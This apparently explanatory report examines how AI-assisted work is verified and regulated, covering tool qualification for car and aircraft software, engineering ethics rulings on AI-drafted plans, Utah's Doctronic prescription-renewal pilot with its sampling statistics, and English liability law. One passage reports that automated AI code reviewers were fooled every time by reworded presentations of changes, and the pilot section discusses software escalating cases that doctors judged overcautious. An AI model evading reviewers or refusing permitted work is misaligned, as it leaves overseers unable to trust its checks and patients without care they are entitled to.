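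The method's weak point is that it doesn't quantify "high confidence". A team could claim TD1 simply because its procedures require a review, even though people who check AI output are prone to automation bias and often miss errors. Suppose an assistant makes one dangerous mistake in every 200 functions, which is 30 mistakes in a project with 6,000 functions. A review that catches 80% of them leaves six. Independent tests that catch 90% of the remainder leave an average of 0.6, provided the tests don't miss the same mistakes as the reviewer. Whether 0.6 is acceptable depends on what the functions control, but a team can't judge that from a written procedure alone. It also needs to measure its catch rates, which it can do by planting errors.

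### Why language models are hard to qualify

To qualify a tool, engineers need to know what it is supposed to do and how it might fail. Wildmoser and colleagues describe two ways of listing possible failures. Engineers can break the tool down into functions, such as loading and writing files, and list what could go wrong in each. Or they can examine only the output and apply prompts such as "too many", "too few" and "wrong" to each part of it.

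An engineer can apply the output method to an AI assistant fairly easily. The function it writes might lack a limit, contain an extra one, or have the wrong value, and knowing this is enough to plan checks. But Wildmoser and colleagues found the function method more valuable when a tool needs qualification, because it identifies the internal functions that engineers should test most thoroughly. A language model has no separate part that reads limits and another that writes comparisons, so the function method gives engineers little help in deciding what to test.

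Makers of conventional tools can also restrict the inputs for which they promise correct results. An AI assistant accepts almost any text, and it may produce different code when a requirement is reworded, or even when the same wording is used on another day. A successful test of the assistant is therefore weak evidence about the code it will write later. But code it has already written doesn't change, so engineers can test that code as thoroughly as they like. This is why it's usually easier to verify an AI tool's output than to qualify the tool.

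Updates also make AI assistants harder to qualify. *A Concept for a Qualifiable (Meta)-Modeling Framework Deployable in Systems and Tools* (2021) notes that qualification applies to one specific application and that the tool's user bears full responsibility for it. The supplier can help by providing a kit of test reports, instructions and known errors. But if the supplier replaces the model behind an AI assistant, the reports no longer describe the tool the engineer is using. A firm that wanted to qualify an assistant would need at least a fixed version.

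The aviation rules are easier to meet for an AI tool that checks code than for one that writes it. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, TQL-5 doesn't require documentation of how the tool was developed, and engineers can treat it as a black box. An AI tool that checked code against a coding standard might therefore qualify if it performed reliably enough in tests, whereas one that wrote unverified level A code would have to meet all 76 objectives. But firms usually buy AI checkers to save reviewers' time. If a firm cuts other checks on level A or B software because of the tool's results, TQL-4 applies, and engineers again have to specify everything the tool does.

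### Language models on engineering work

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, tested an AI assistant on car software from AUMOVIO, an automotive supplier. They had language models regenerate 822 functions from each function's requirements, documentation and context. AUMOVIO's engineers had written the original functions before they had the assistant. Simple pattern-matching programs then counted violations of rules based on two industry standards, MISRA and AUTOSAR. The coding rules include checking that a memory address is valid before using it, and the architecture rules cover how parts of the software fit together.

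The comparison centred on Qwen3-32B, a model released for others to adapt. The researchers gave one version the rules and context with each request, and gave two others extra training on AUMOVIO's code. On C functions, the version without extra training did best, averaging 1.22 coding violations and 0.54 architecture violations per function. On C++, a version trained on a cleaned-up set of functions did best, averaging 1.25 coding violations and 0.02 architecture violations, but it did worst of the three on C, with 1.67 of each. Extra training on a company's own code therefore didn't reliably make the model better at following the rules. Two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon Nova Pro, had more violations than the best Qwen version in both languages, though newer models might do better.

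The generated C code also broke fewer of the rules than the engineers' own code. Zinovyeva and colleagues do not accept this as proof that the assistant writes safer software. The models had received the same rules that the researchers then used to score them, so the result reflects what the checkers measure. The checkers also can't follow data through a program or judge what the code means. For example, a function with a lower limit of 600 instead of 800 could pass every check. The study measures whether code has the form the rules require, which is useful to know but does not show that the code is safe.

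Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant for two weeks on current projects. It could generate code, edit it or verify it against the rules, and the developers reported using verification most, including on code they had written themselves. Zinovyeva and colleagues had deliberately let developers start this check on any code, instead of leaving the AI to decide when to check its work. They argue that a model is badly placed to judge whether its own code needs scrutiny. They also cite research in which how a code change was presented swayed automated reviewers, and an attacker who kept rewording the presentation got past them in every case tested.

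The check is therefore independent only in that the developer decides when to run it. It uses the same rules the assistant follows when it writes code, so both miss anything the rules leave out. The researchers say that production use requires established automotive checking software. Most of them worked for Amazon Web Services, which hosts the system. Their two-week survey of nine people shows what the participants liked but does not show how many errors they caught.

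Zinovyeva and colleagues also summarise earlier tests. In one from 2024, a system for programming industrial controllers checked and corrected its code repeatedly. The share of successful programs rose from 47% to 72%, though more than a quarter still failed, and experts' ratings of quality rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10. In a 2025 test, four popular chatbots produced no code that complied with MISRA's C++ rules unless users gave them further help.

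Other engineering trials have focused on speed. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (April 2026) reported that an AI tool from Everstar had written a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. The US Department of Energy said a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert who reviewed the chapter called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. According to the department's own account, the tool worked from an existing safety analysis, so the trial tested whether it could convert a document, not whether it could work out how a reactor might fail.

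The day also covers only the writing. Reading 208 pages at five minutes a page would take more than 17 hours, and tracing each value back to the original analysis would take longer. The department says the demonstration shows that AI can improve accuracy as well as efficiency. A faster draft supports the efficiency claim, but to support the accuracy claim, someone would need to compare the number of errors in the chapter with the number in one written by people.

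### What aviation and nuclear regulators accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has applied the older logic of tool qualification to AI. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says AI tools may not need qualification if their output is "fully and independently verified". If an organisation relies on the output for safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA offers this as a contribution to international discussion, and its detailed rules on AI are still proposals.

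A reviewer who reads one AI-written function in ten has not "fully" verified the output, and neither has one who reads all of them too quickly to notice a wrong limit. EASA also warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the role expected of that person is realistic in abnormal conditions. A company that wants to avoid qualifying the tool would have to show that its reviewers have the time and information to follow its procedures.

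Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets goals instead of prescribing methods. The company that runs an installation must make the safety case, a documented argument that it has reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a project in which regulators and nuclear companies discussed two proposed uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. They found no fundamental reason why either use would conflict with existing rules. ONR adds that a company might need extra protective measures early in operation, until it understands the risks better.

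This is a much weaker endorsement of AI-assisted engineering than it may seem. Both proposals used AI to interpret images, which is little evidence that a language model can draft a safety case, and ONR states that the findings aren't a formal regulatory position. The approach lets companies choose their evidence, but each company has to make its own argument for using a tool, so it can't defend an unsafe one by pointing to a list of approved software.

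### The ethics board's three questions

Tool qualification governs the software that engineers use to develop cars and aircraft. For most work that a licensed engineer seals, the rules focus on the engineer. The ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) considered AI-drafted groundwater plans in Case 24-2, which shows how this approach works and where it becomes difficult.

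In that case, an engineer sealed a report and plans that AI had drafted. The engineer had checked the report thoroughly but the plans only briefly, and the plans turned out to lack required safety features. The engineer had several years' experience, had monitored the site for over a year, and was known for strong technical work. The engineer felt less sure about writing, though, and had relied on a mentor, who had since retired, to review drafts. The engineer didn't tell the client about the AI. The client remarked that the report read as if two people had written it, because the introduction was much more polished than the analysis of the monitoring data.

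NSPE's board found that using AI for the report was partly ethical. Because the engineer was competent in the subject and had checked the draft thoroughly, much as one would check an intern's, the board considered the report to be under the engineer's direction and control. It also saw no deception in using AI to help with the writing. It objected to the unauthorised use of the client's information and the missing citations.

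The board reasoned that entering the data into an "open-source interface" amounted to making it public. This seems to confuse the software's licence with what happens to the data. Anyone may inspect and use the code of open-source software, but an engineer can run it on an office computer without sending data anywhere. A closed commercial service may store everything a user types. The engineer needed the client's permission if the data left the firm's control, whatever licence the software had.

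The board also asked whether it was ethical to use AI to draft the plans and then review them only at a high level. It found that using the tool was not unethical in itself, but sealing the plans without responsible charge of them was. It referred to an earlier case, 98-3, about a CD-ROM advertised as letting people who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. The board had found it unethical for an engineer to rely on such a product to offer design services in an unfamiliar field. The groundwater engineer did not lack competence in that way, but had lost the mentor's review and had not replaced it. The board wanted AI-generated work to get at least as much scrutiny as human work. An engineer should set the limits of the problem in advance, challenge what the software proposes, and accept a design only after understanding it.

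Finally, the board concluded that the engineer did not have to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider disclosing AI that plays a significant role. But in its discussion, the board says that AI "fundamentally shaped" the documents and that this warranted disclosure under the rule on giving credit for engineering work. An engineer can rely on the conclusion, but disclosure is safer, and here it might have led the client to check the plans more carefully.

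The ruling is also in tension with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, which says that reviewing documents after someone else has prepared them isn't enough. The board accepted the AI-drafted report largely because the engineer had reviewed it well. The two can be reconciled if responsible charge concerns engineering decisions. An introduction that describes a known contaminant contains few such decisions, and the engineer could check its facts against published sources. A set of plans consists almost entirely of decisions, such as where a pipe runs and which valve shuts it, and the software had made many of them before the engineer saw the plans.

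### What North Carolina wants on file

In July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved guidelines for engineers who use AI. Under the guidelines, an engineer must oversee all the data that goes into the AI, and a licensed person must have verified that the data is accurate and complete. The engineer should also be directly involved in reviewing the work, both while it is in progress and at the end. Engineers should not use AI to take on projects in which they aren't already competent.

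The sensible reading of the board's requirement that engineers be able to reproduce the output without AI is that they must be able to reach an equivalent engineering result by other means. Reproducing the output exactly would be impossible, since an AI tool may not produce the same drawing twice itself. For a pipe, the other means could be calculating the flow and diameter by hand. For a large structure, hand calculation would be impractical, but the wording doesn't rule out conventional analysis software. The guideline requires the ability to reproduce the output but doesn't say that the engineer must do so every time. An engineer could have the ability, not use it, and miss the same wrong dimension as one who lacked it.

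The record-keeping guidelines partly close this gap. Besides the data inputs and outputs, engineers should keep calculations, drawings, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool and validation procedures, in a form that supports their claim to have been in responsible charge. For the groundwater plans, a useful file would contain the verified site data, the software version and the instructions given to it, the first drawings it returned, the engineer's own calculations, and the changes that followed. It would also list the safety features required by local rules and where each appears on the plans. The engineer in the NSPE case would probably have noticed that something was missing while completing that list.

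These files resemble the evidence a car engineer collects to justify a rating of TD1. But the North Carolina guidelines set no grades and leave each engineer to decide how much validation a tool needs. A small firm gets little help with that decision. ISO 26262 would at least require the firm to ask which of the tool's errors could injure someone and who would notice them.

### Can a signature still mean full control?

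The argument for letting engineers seal work made with AI tools is that they have rarely produced everything they seal. In Case 90-6, more than three decades ago, NSPE's board held that an engineer could ethically seal documents made with computer-assisted design tools, including documents that other engineers had prepared under his or her direction. A senior engineer doesn't draw every line of a bridge, and the developers of flight software don't read every instruction that a compiler produces. They control the result by deciding what it must do and testing whether it does. On this view, a signature has always meant that the engineer made or approved the important decisions and has good reason to trust the rest. An AI tool changes how the drawing is made, but the engineer can still set the requirements, reject bad proposals and verify the outcome.

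The case for saying no begins with the difference between software and an intern. A supervisor can ask an intern why a valve is in a particular place, and learn from a hesitant answer that the intern guessed. A language model will produce a reason just as readily when its choice was a guess. The supervisor also watches the intern's work develop over weeks and learns which parts need attention. An engineer who receives a complete set of plans in a few minutes has no such contact with the design. Omissions are a particular danger, because a neat drawing doesn't reveal that a safety feature is missing. Aircraft makers trust compiled code only after extensive tests of the finished software, which weakens the comparison with compilers, because nobody can test a flood barrier in the same way before building it.

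Another objection is economic, because firms buy these tools to save time, and the more thoroughly an engineer checks the output, the less time they save. If a set of plans would take 40 hours to prepare by hand and the AI produces them in one, a firm may hope to pay for only five hours of review. An engineer who needs 25 hours to recalculate the critical dimensions and go through the regulations would still save the firm 14. But if the manager has budgeted six hours in total, the engineer will have to sign without finishing those checks, and the signature will mean less than it did before.

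The stronger position is that a signature can still mean full control, but only for some ways of using AI. An engineer who fixes the loads, materials, safety features and main layout, lets the software draw them, and then checks the critical values by a separate method has made the decisions that matter. An engineer who first sees those decisions on a finished drawing has only reviewed a design that someone else, or no person at all, made. Under North Carolina's guidelines, an engineer should be able to answer questions about the decisions behind the work, which suggests a practical test. Before the engineer seals the plans, a colleague could pick ten safety-related features and ask why each one is there, what would happen without it, and which calculation or rule supports it. The plans aren't ready to seal if the engineer has to ask the software for the answers.

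## When may an AI tool act without a person checking each case?

An engineer can examine AI-drafted plans before sealing them, but when a tool acts by itself, a person sees each case only afterwards or never. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that could eventually let software from Doctronic renew prescriptions this way for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes it as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in such decisions.

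Utah chose staged authorisation, in which an AI tool starts under close supervision and gains independence as evidence of safe performance accumulates. How well this protects patients depends on how much evidence the state requires at each stage and who gathers it.

### What the software may renew

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules so a company can test a product under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties had signed by 24 October 2025 despite its title, sets the terms on which Doctronic's software may renew prescriptions. A patient first proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the name on the label matches the patient's and looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a network that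 holds dispensing records. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it is working and what else the patient takes, and screens for side effects, allergies and recent illness. If the answers fit its clinical guidelines, it sends the pharmacy a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, including contraceptives, blood thinners and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

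Hydralazine and hydroxyzine are both on the list. Suppose the woman with the rash has taken hydralazine by mistake for a month and asks for more. The drug name she gives will match the bottle and the dispensing record, because all three repeat the original error. The software can catch this error, which a doctor and a pharmacist missed, only by asking what the medicine is for and recognising that hydralazine doesn't treat an itchy rash. Otherwise, she could get another 90 days of the wrong drug.

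The software must refer a case to a doctor if the patient's information conflicts, if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from AI and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) describes one referral, in which the software turned down a normally eligible prescription that a reporter had recently refilled and transferred the reporter to a video call with a doctor.

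### Three phases

In phase one, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the software issues renewals for the next 1,000 patients, and doctors review all of them afterwards. In phase three, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Published accounts of the phases differ. Axios, crediting Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a 10% sample. The Office's director can amend the protocol in writing, so the terms may have changed since the signing. But the Utah Department of Commerce's April letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), still requires a clinician to review phase-two renewals soon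 after the software issues them, which fits the signed text.

The choice between 250 patients and 250 prescriptions per class matters a lot for rare but dangerous drugs. Five of the 192 drugs prevent blood clots. If 250 patients were spread evenly across the list, only six or seven would be taking one of those five. Even if doctors found no errors in seven patients, the error rate could still be as high as 35%. A rule of 250 per class would make doctors check 250 renewals of those drugs, and 2,250 renewals across all classes.

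The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but it sets no score the company must reach. Under the agreement, phase one ends after 250 patients. In its April letter, the state adds that Doctronic must first show consistent safety, but it gives no figure either.

### The terms on liability and cancellation

Utah agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for prescription renewals that follow the agreement. It gave similar protection to doctors who are only the named prescribers for AI renewals and have no direct contact with the patient or other health professionals. The protection covers only enforcement by the state's licensing division, so an injured patient can still sue. Doctronic has agreed to hold the Office and the division harmless from claims arising from its work.

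Doctronic's own terms of service would make such a lawsuit harder. The terms, as described in a May memorandum by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, state that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and deny that the service creates a doctor–patient relationship. They also cap damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever is greater. The Office argued that Doctronic is in practice exercising the kind of clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to claims about renewals. Without those changes, Doctronic could still argue that a patient who kept the right to sue under the state's agreement can recover no more than $200.

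Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations, the Office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem, and the agreement becomes void if the plan isn't adequate. No error rate automatically ends the pilot, so withdrawal depends on officials noticing a problem and judging it serious enough.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months, all from phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review a recommended renewal agreed 91% of the time. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second doctor then reviewed those cases. At least one doctor found the renewal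 appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. The table shows these percentages as numbers of cases.

| What happened | Cases per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, and the first doctor agreed | 65.5 |
| AI recommended renewal, and only the second doctor agreed | 4.3 |
| AI recommended renewal, and neither doctor agreed | 2.2 |
| AI escalated, and the doctor thought this appropriate | 19.3 |
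| AI escalated, and the doctor thought this overcautious | 8.7 |

Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small but doesn't give its size. Under the signed terms, phase one covers only 250 patients, so the results probably come from at most that many, though some patients renewed several medicines. If there had been 250 requests, the software would have recommended 180 renewals, about five of which neither doctor would have accepted. The true rate of such recommendations could then be anywhere from about 1% to 6%.

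The 97% figure also favors the software because the second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If a second doctor would also have questioned 9% of the renewals that the first approved, both doctors would have accepted only about 83% of all renewals (0.91 × 0.91). The 91% figure better reflects how often a single doctor would be satisfied, although a request for laboratory results doesn't mean that the renewal would have harmed anyone.

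Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the renewals. They had professional reasons to be careful, but their employer needs them to agree with the software at a high rate before it can move to the next phase. They also knew what the software had recommended before they judged each renewal, which makes automation bias more likely. Fierce Healthcare reported that the state had begun an independent review, but gave no findings from it.

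Early safety reports are reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated disagreements between the software and doctors on a published risk scale, and none scored above "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the software had found possible weaknesses, but the Office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. However, a doctor had approved every renewal, so these results don't show how safe the software would be without that check.

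Doctronic may also change the system that phase one tested. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. That would help patients who had to wait unnecessarily. But the extra approvals would come from cases in which the software had found a reason to stop, and the doctors' agreement rate on the easier cases is weak evidence about those. The Office wrote in its data sheet that overcaution is welcome in a new system and that the Office isn't rushing to reduce it. It would be sensible to require doctors to check the newly approved kinds of case in advance, as they did in phase one.

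### What 250 clean cases would show

Suppose phase one had produced 250 renewals with no errors. By the 3/n rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%. At that rate, 10,000 renewals would include 120 mistakes. The upper limit rises to 1.7% if the 250 are patients who make one request each, because the software recommended renewal for only 72% of requests and doctors would have checked only about 180 recommended renewals.

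If phase two were perfect, there would be 1,250 clean renewals across both phases, and the limit would fall to 0.24%. That is still more than twice one in 1,000, the rate that an auditor would need 3,000 clean cases to demonstrate. The limit also applies only to the mix of drugs and patients in the first two phases. If healthier people signed up first, or if Doctronic later added riskier drugs, the true rate could rise above 0.24%. The company's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add medicines such as the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes once the software has proved safe.

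The evidence from before the launch can't make up for the small numbers. Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations in which its AI and the doctors chose the same top diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study. The study tested the software on new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an old treatment still suits the patient.

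### What a 10% sample would find

In phase three, most renewals would go out without a doctor ever seeing them. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals, one in 1,000 is wrong, and doctors review a random 10%. The chance that their sample contains any error at all is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

More than a third of the time, the doctors would find nothing wrong even though about ten patients had received a wrong renewal. With a 5% sample, the minimum in the agreement, the chance of finding at least one error falls to 39%. These figures assume that doctors recognise every error in the sample. If they noticed only 60% of those errors, a 10% sample would reveal an error 45% of the time.

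On average, a 10% sample contains only one of the ten errors, and doctors find it after the pharmacy has received the renewal. Sampling is better at revealing a change in the software. If doctors review 1,000 renewals a month and an update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 0.5%, the expected number of errors in the sample rises from one to five. Suspending the software after any month with four or more errors in the sample would catch the change in the first month about 73% of the time. It would wrongly suspend unchanged software in about 2% of months.

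Doctors can also sample high-risk drugs more heavily. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 renewals are for high-risk drugs, and these contain five of the ten errors. If the doctors use half of their 1,000 reviews on those drugs, the chance of finding at least one error rises to about 98%. They would still need to sample the other drugs, because a list of high-risk drugs may leave out one that the software handles badly.

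Doctronic's protocol adds a language model that reviews every conversation, including those that doctors don't sample. But the reviewing model can make the same mistakes as the one it checks. Doctors could estimate how many mistakes it misses by reviewing a sample of the conversations it passed.

### The licensing board asks for a halt

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter that the state suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter. They wrote that they had learned of the agreement only once the software was live, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to share performance results with the state medical board. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a doctor has to reassess the dose, side effects and interactions each time. Patients who keep refilling without this reassessment, they wrote,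 may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. Its officials said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They invited the board to look at the data with them and help assess future proposals.

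The state's answer works well for phase one, when patients get at least as much review as the board was asking for, but it does much less to address the concern about phases two and three, when the software would issue renewals before any review. The board's account of ordinary practice can also be challenged, because the Office's memorandum describes clinics where a covering doctor works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. This weakens the comparison between the software and a careful doctor, but it doesn't show that the software is any better than a hurried one. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

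Michelle Mello of Stanford had already criticised the pilot's design in *JAMA Health Forum* in March. A summary of *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists limited evidence before launch, no plan for independent evaluation or for publishing Doctronic's findings, and terms of service that disclaim liability. It also warns that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups, so easier renewals could lead some patients to miss preventive care. TechTarget also reports her concern about "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

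Utah has since acted on some of this by publishing the five-month results, beginning an independent review and proposing changes to the terms of service. It has not yet shown that the pilot helps patients. The Office had no robust evidence of benefit in the spring because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. If the usual estimate is right, about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, so the potential benefit is large. But the pilot can prevent such deaths only among people who would otherwise have gone without their medicine, and nobody has counted how many of Doctronic's users are in that group.

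### How much must the software know about the patient?

A Surescripts record shows which medicines pharmacies dispensed. A full health record also contains test results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes that a doctor has stopped a drug. In its memorandum of 6 May, the Office considered whether Doctronic should have to see this fuller record before renewing any prescription.

Under the strictest option, the software could issue a renewal only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient accepted a free video appointment. Under the second, Doctronic would have to recommend both and write down the reason if the patient declined. The Office could also leave the terms unchanged. It recommended the second option, mainly to avoid excluding people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah's adults by one estimate. It also noted that a pharmacist in Utah may already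 give an emergency refill of many drugs without the prescriber's approval or a full record.

The memorandum acknowledges the limits of that comparison. A pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and may remember their history, and missing information matters most in long-term treatment. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar objection, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril and Doctronic's software can't.

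The Office's main argument for the softer option is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a full record matters most. But the list includes metformin, for which the memorandum itself names kidney tests as relevant, and levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid tests. The Office also counts phase one's review of every renewal as a safeguard, but in phase two that review would come too late to stop a renewal.

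Its proposals for particular drugs probably offer more protection than asking patients to share their records, because patients can decline. It recommends that Doctronic stop renewing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. Patients on three of the drugs that prevent clots would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, start with a 30-day supply and see a doctor at about day 90. The software could never renew a short, tapering course of steroids by itself.

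### New pilots with a pass mark

Seven months after the launch, Doctronic's pilot was still in phase one. Its agreement lasts 12 months from October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to a year. Without the extension, the pilot would probably end before producing much evidence on software acting alone.

Utah has meanwhile approved three more health pilots, which it announced on 5 October 2026 along with agreements that let the state's two largest health systems propose their own. One pilot uses AI to plan pelvic-floor physiotherapy. In another, August AI will renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that this pilot draws on lessons from Doctronic's. The pilot adds outside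 evaluators, better links to health records, clearer accountability for the company and a formula for rating each drug's risk. The licensing board now has a working group to help review applications, though one of its members said this is not a blanket approval.

The third company, Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic because its software can write first-time prescriptions, though only for acne treatments applied to the skin. Unlike Doctronic's agreement, Nolla's sets a standard the software must meet before advancing a phase. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that the software's prescriptions must match the reviewing doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time, and that it must miss no "hard stop", meaning a patient who must not have the drug. Even in the last phase, doctors will review at least 10% of cases.

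A pass mark is a clear improvement, but the first phase covers only 100 patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. In the next phase, doctors review prescriptions for about 500 patients afterwards. Software that agreed with doctors 92% of the time on average would have about an 18% chance of scoring 95 or more out of 100. The rule on hard stops is a weak test if few patients who should be refused the drug turn up. With ten such patients, software that missed 10% of them on average would still pass 35% of the time. Evaluators could fix this at little expense by posing as a few hundred patients who should be refused the drug for hidden reasons.

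The state would also have to define agreement. Doctronic's 91% would fail a 95% test and its 97% would pass, though both figures are for the same renewals. Counting only the first doctor's decision would be safer, because a company couldn't then raise its score by seeking second opinions only when the first doctor disagreed.

None of these agreements overrides federal law, including the FDA's authority over software that counts as a medical device. Utah also hasn't decided which decisions AI should never make. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told FOX 13 News that nobody knows yet, though she always wants "a human involved somewhere". That description is broad enough to include a doctor who reads one in every 20 renewals, a month later.

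### Britain's national commission

Utah sets its conditions company by company, while Britain is considering a framework for the whole health system. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the government, published its recommendations on 10 September. Its work covers software safety, accountability, clinical practice and how organisations govern their tools, and it calls for regulation that "evolves alongside the technology itself". The government promised a separate response on how it would take the recommendations forward. The recommendations do not change what any tool is permitted to do unless ministers or regulators act on them.

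In Utah, one office can quickly let Doctronic into phase two on the evidence of a few hundred patients, tighten the drug list by written amendment, or end the pilot with a notice. This flexibility is useful while so little is known, but it also explains why one company has to reach 95% agreement and another has no set target. A national framework could hold every developer to the same published standard, though officials would probably take longer to change it when a fault came to light.

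Either approach would be safer if the conditions were set before the first patient. For prescription renewals, a regulator might require 3,000 cases without an error, as judged by doctors the company doesn't employ, before the software could issue renewals by itself. Each high-risk drug class would need its own count. After any update to the model, the software would go back to full review until it had passed the planted cases again, and four errors in a monthly sample of 1,000 would suspend it. At Doctronic's pace, 3,000 cases could take years, so the regulator might accept a weaker standard for antihistamines than for blood thinners.

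## Who answers for the harm when AI-assisted work goes wrong?

Suppose a doctor in an English hospital dictates an order for hydroxyzine for a woman with a rash, and the hospital's AI tool enters it as hydralazine. The doctor signs the entry without noticing, and a pharmacist approves it. The woman's blood pressure drops, and she faints on the stairs and breaks her hip. The doctor may well be liable. It is harder to say whether the pharmacist who approved the mistake, the hospital that bought the tool and the developer that made it are liable too.

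She can't sue the tool, because AI has no legal personality in English law. The law has to connect her injury to a person or an organisation, and it has five ways of doing so.

| Route | Who faces it | What someone must show | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional discipline | Pharmacist | Practice below the regulator's standards | A warning, restrictions or loss of registration |
| Negligence | Pharmacist, hospital or developer | A duty of care, a lack of reasonable care, and harm resulting from it | Compensation |
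| Product liability | Developer | A defective product that caused the harm, whether or not anyone was careless | Compensation |
| Contract | Usually the developer, at the hospital's suit | A broken promise | Money for the hospital, seldom for the patient |
| Insurance | Insurer | A policy that covers the loss | Payment on behalf of whoever is liable |

### The pharmacist

The regulator would probably contact the pharmacist whatever the courts did. In its April 2026 position statement, the GPhC holds pharmacists "personally accountable for all decisions and actions when using AI". It expects them to know a tool's limitations, review its output for accuracy and explain how they exercised their own judgement. If someone complained about the hydralazine, the GPhC could investigate whether the pharmacist had judged the order or accepted it without question. It wouldn't need proof that the approval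 caused the fall, and the woman would receive no money from its decision.

To get compensation, she would have to prove negligence. Under the Bolam test, from a 1957 case, professionals aren't negligent if a responsible body of their colleagues would support what they did. A later case, Bolitho, lets a court reject that support if it doesn't withstand logical analysis. Keystone Law's *What are the risks of using AI in pharmacy?* (2026) predicts that both tests will apply to AI. It suggests the difficulty will be proving what a reasonable pharmacist does with a tool that few have used for long.

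The claim against the pharmacist would probably succeed because the order said "for itching". Comparing a drug with the reason for it is central to the clinical check, and few pharmacists would testify that hydralazine suits an itchy rash. But if the order had given no reason and the patient's record had listed high blood pressure, most pharmacists might have approved it too. The claim would then fail, even though the tool had made the same mistake.

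An AI model can injure someone without inventing a medicine, by entering the name of a real one for the wrong patient. Keystone Law is therefore too reassuring when it thinks that dispensing may change little because generative AI "cannot hallucinate a drug or prescription".

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest account of how English courts might treat AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, which published it in July 2026. Its main conclusion is that existing law can deal with AI without a special regime, though courts don't have to follow it, as Pinsent Masons points out.

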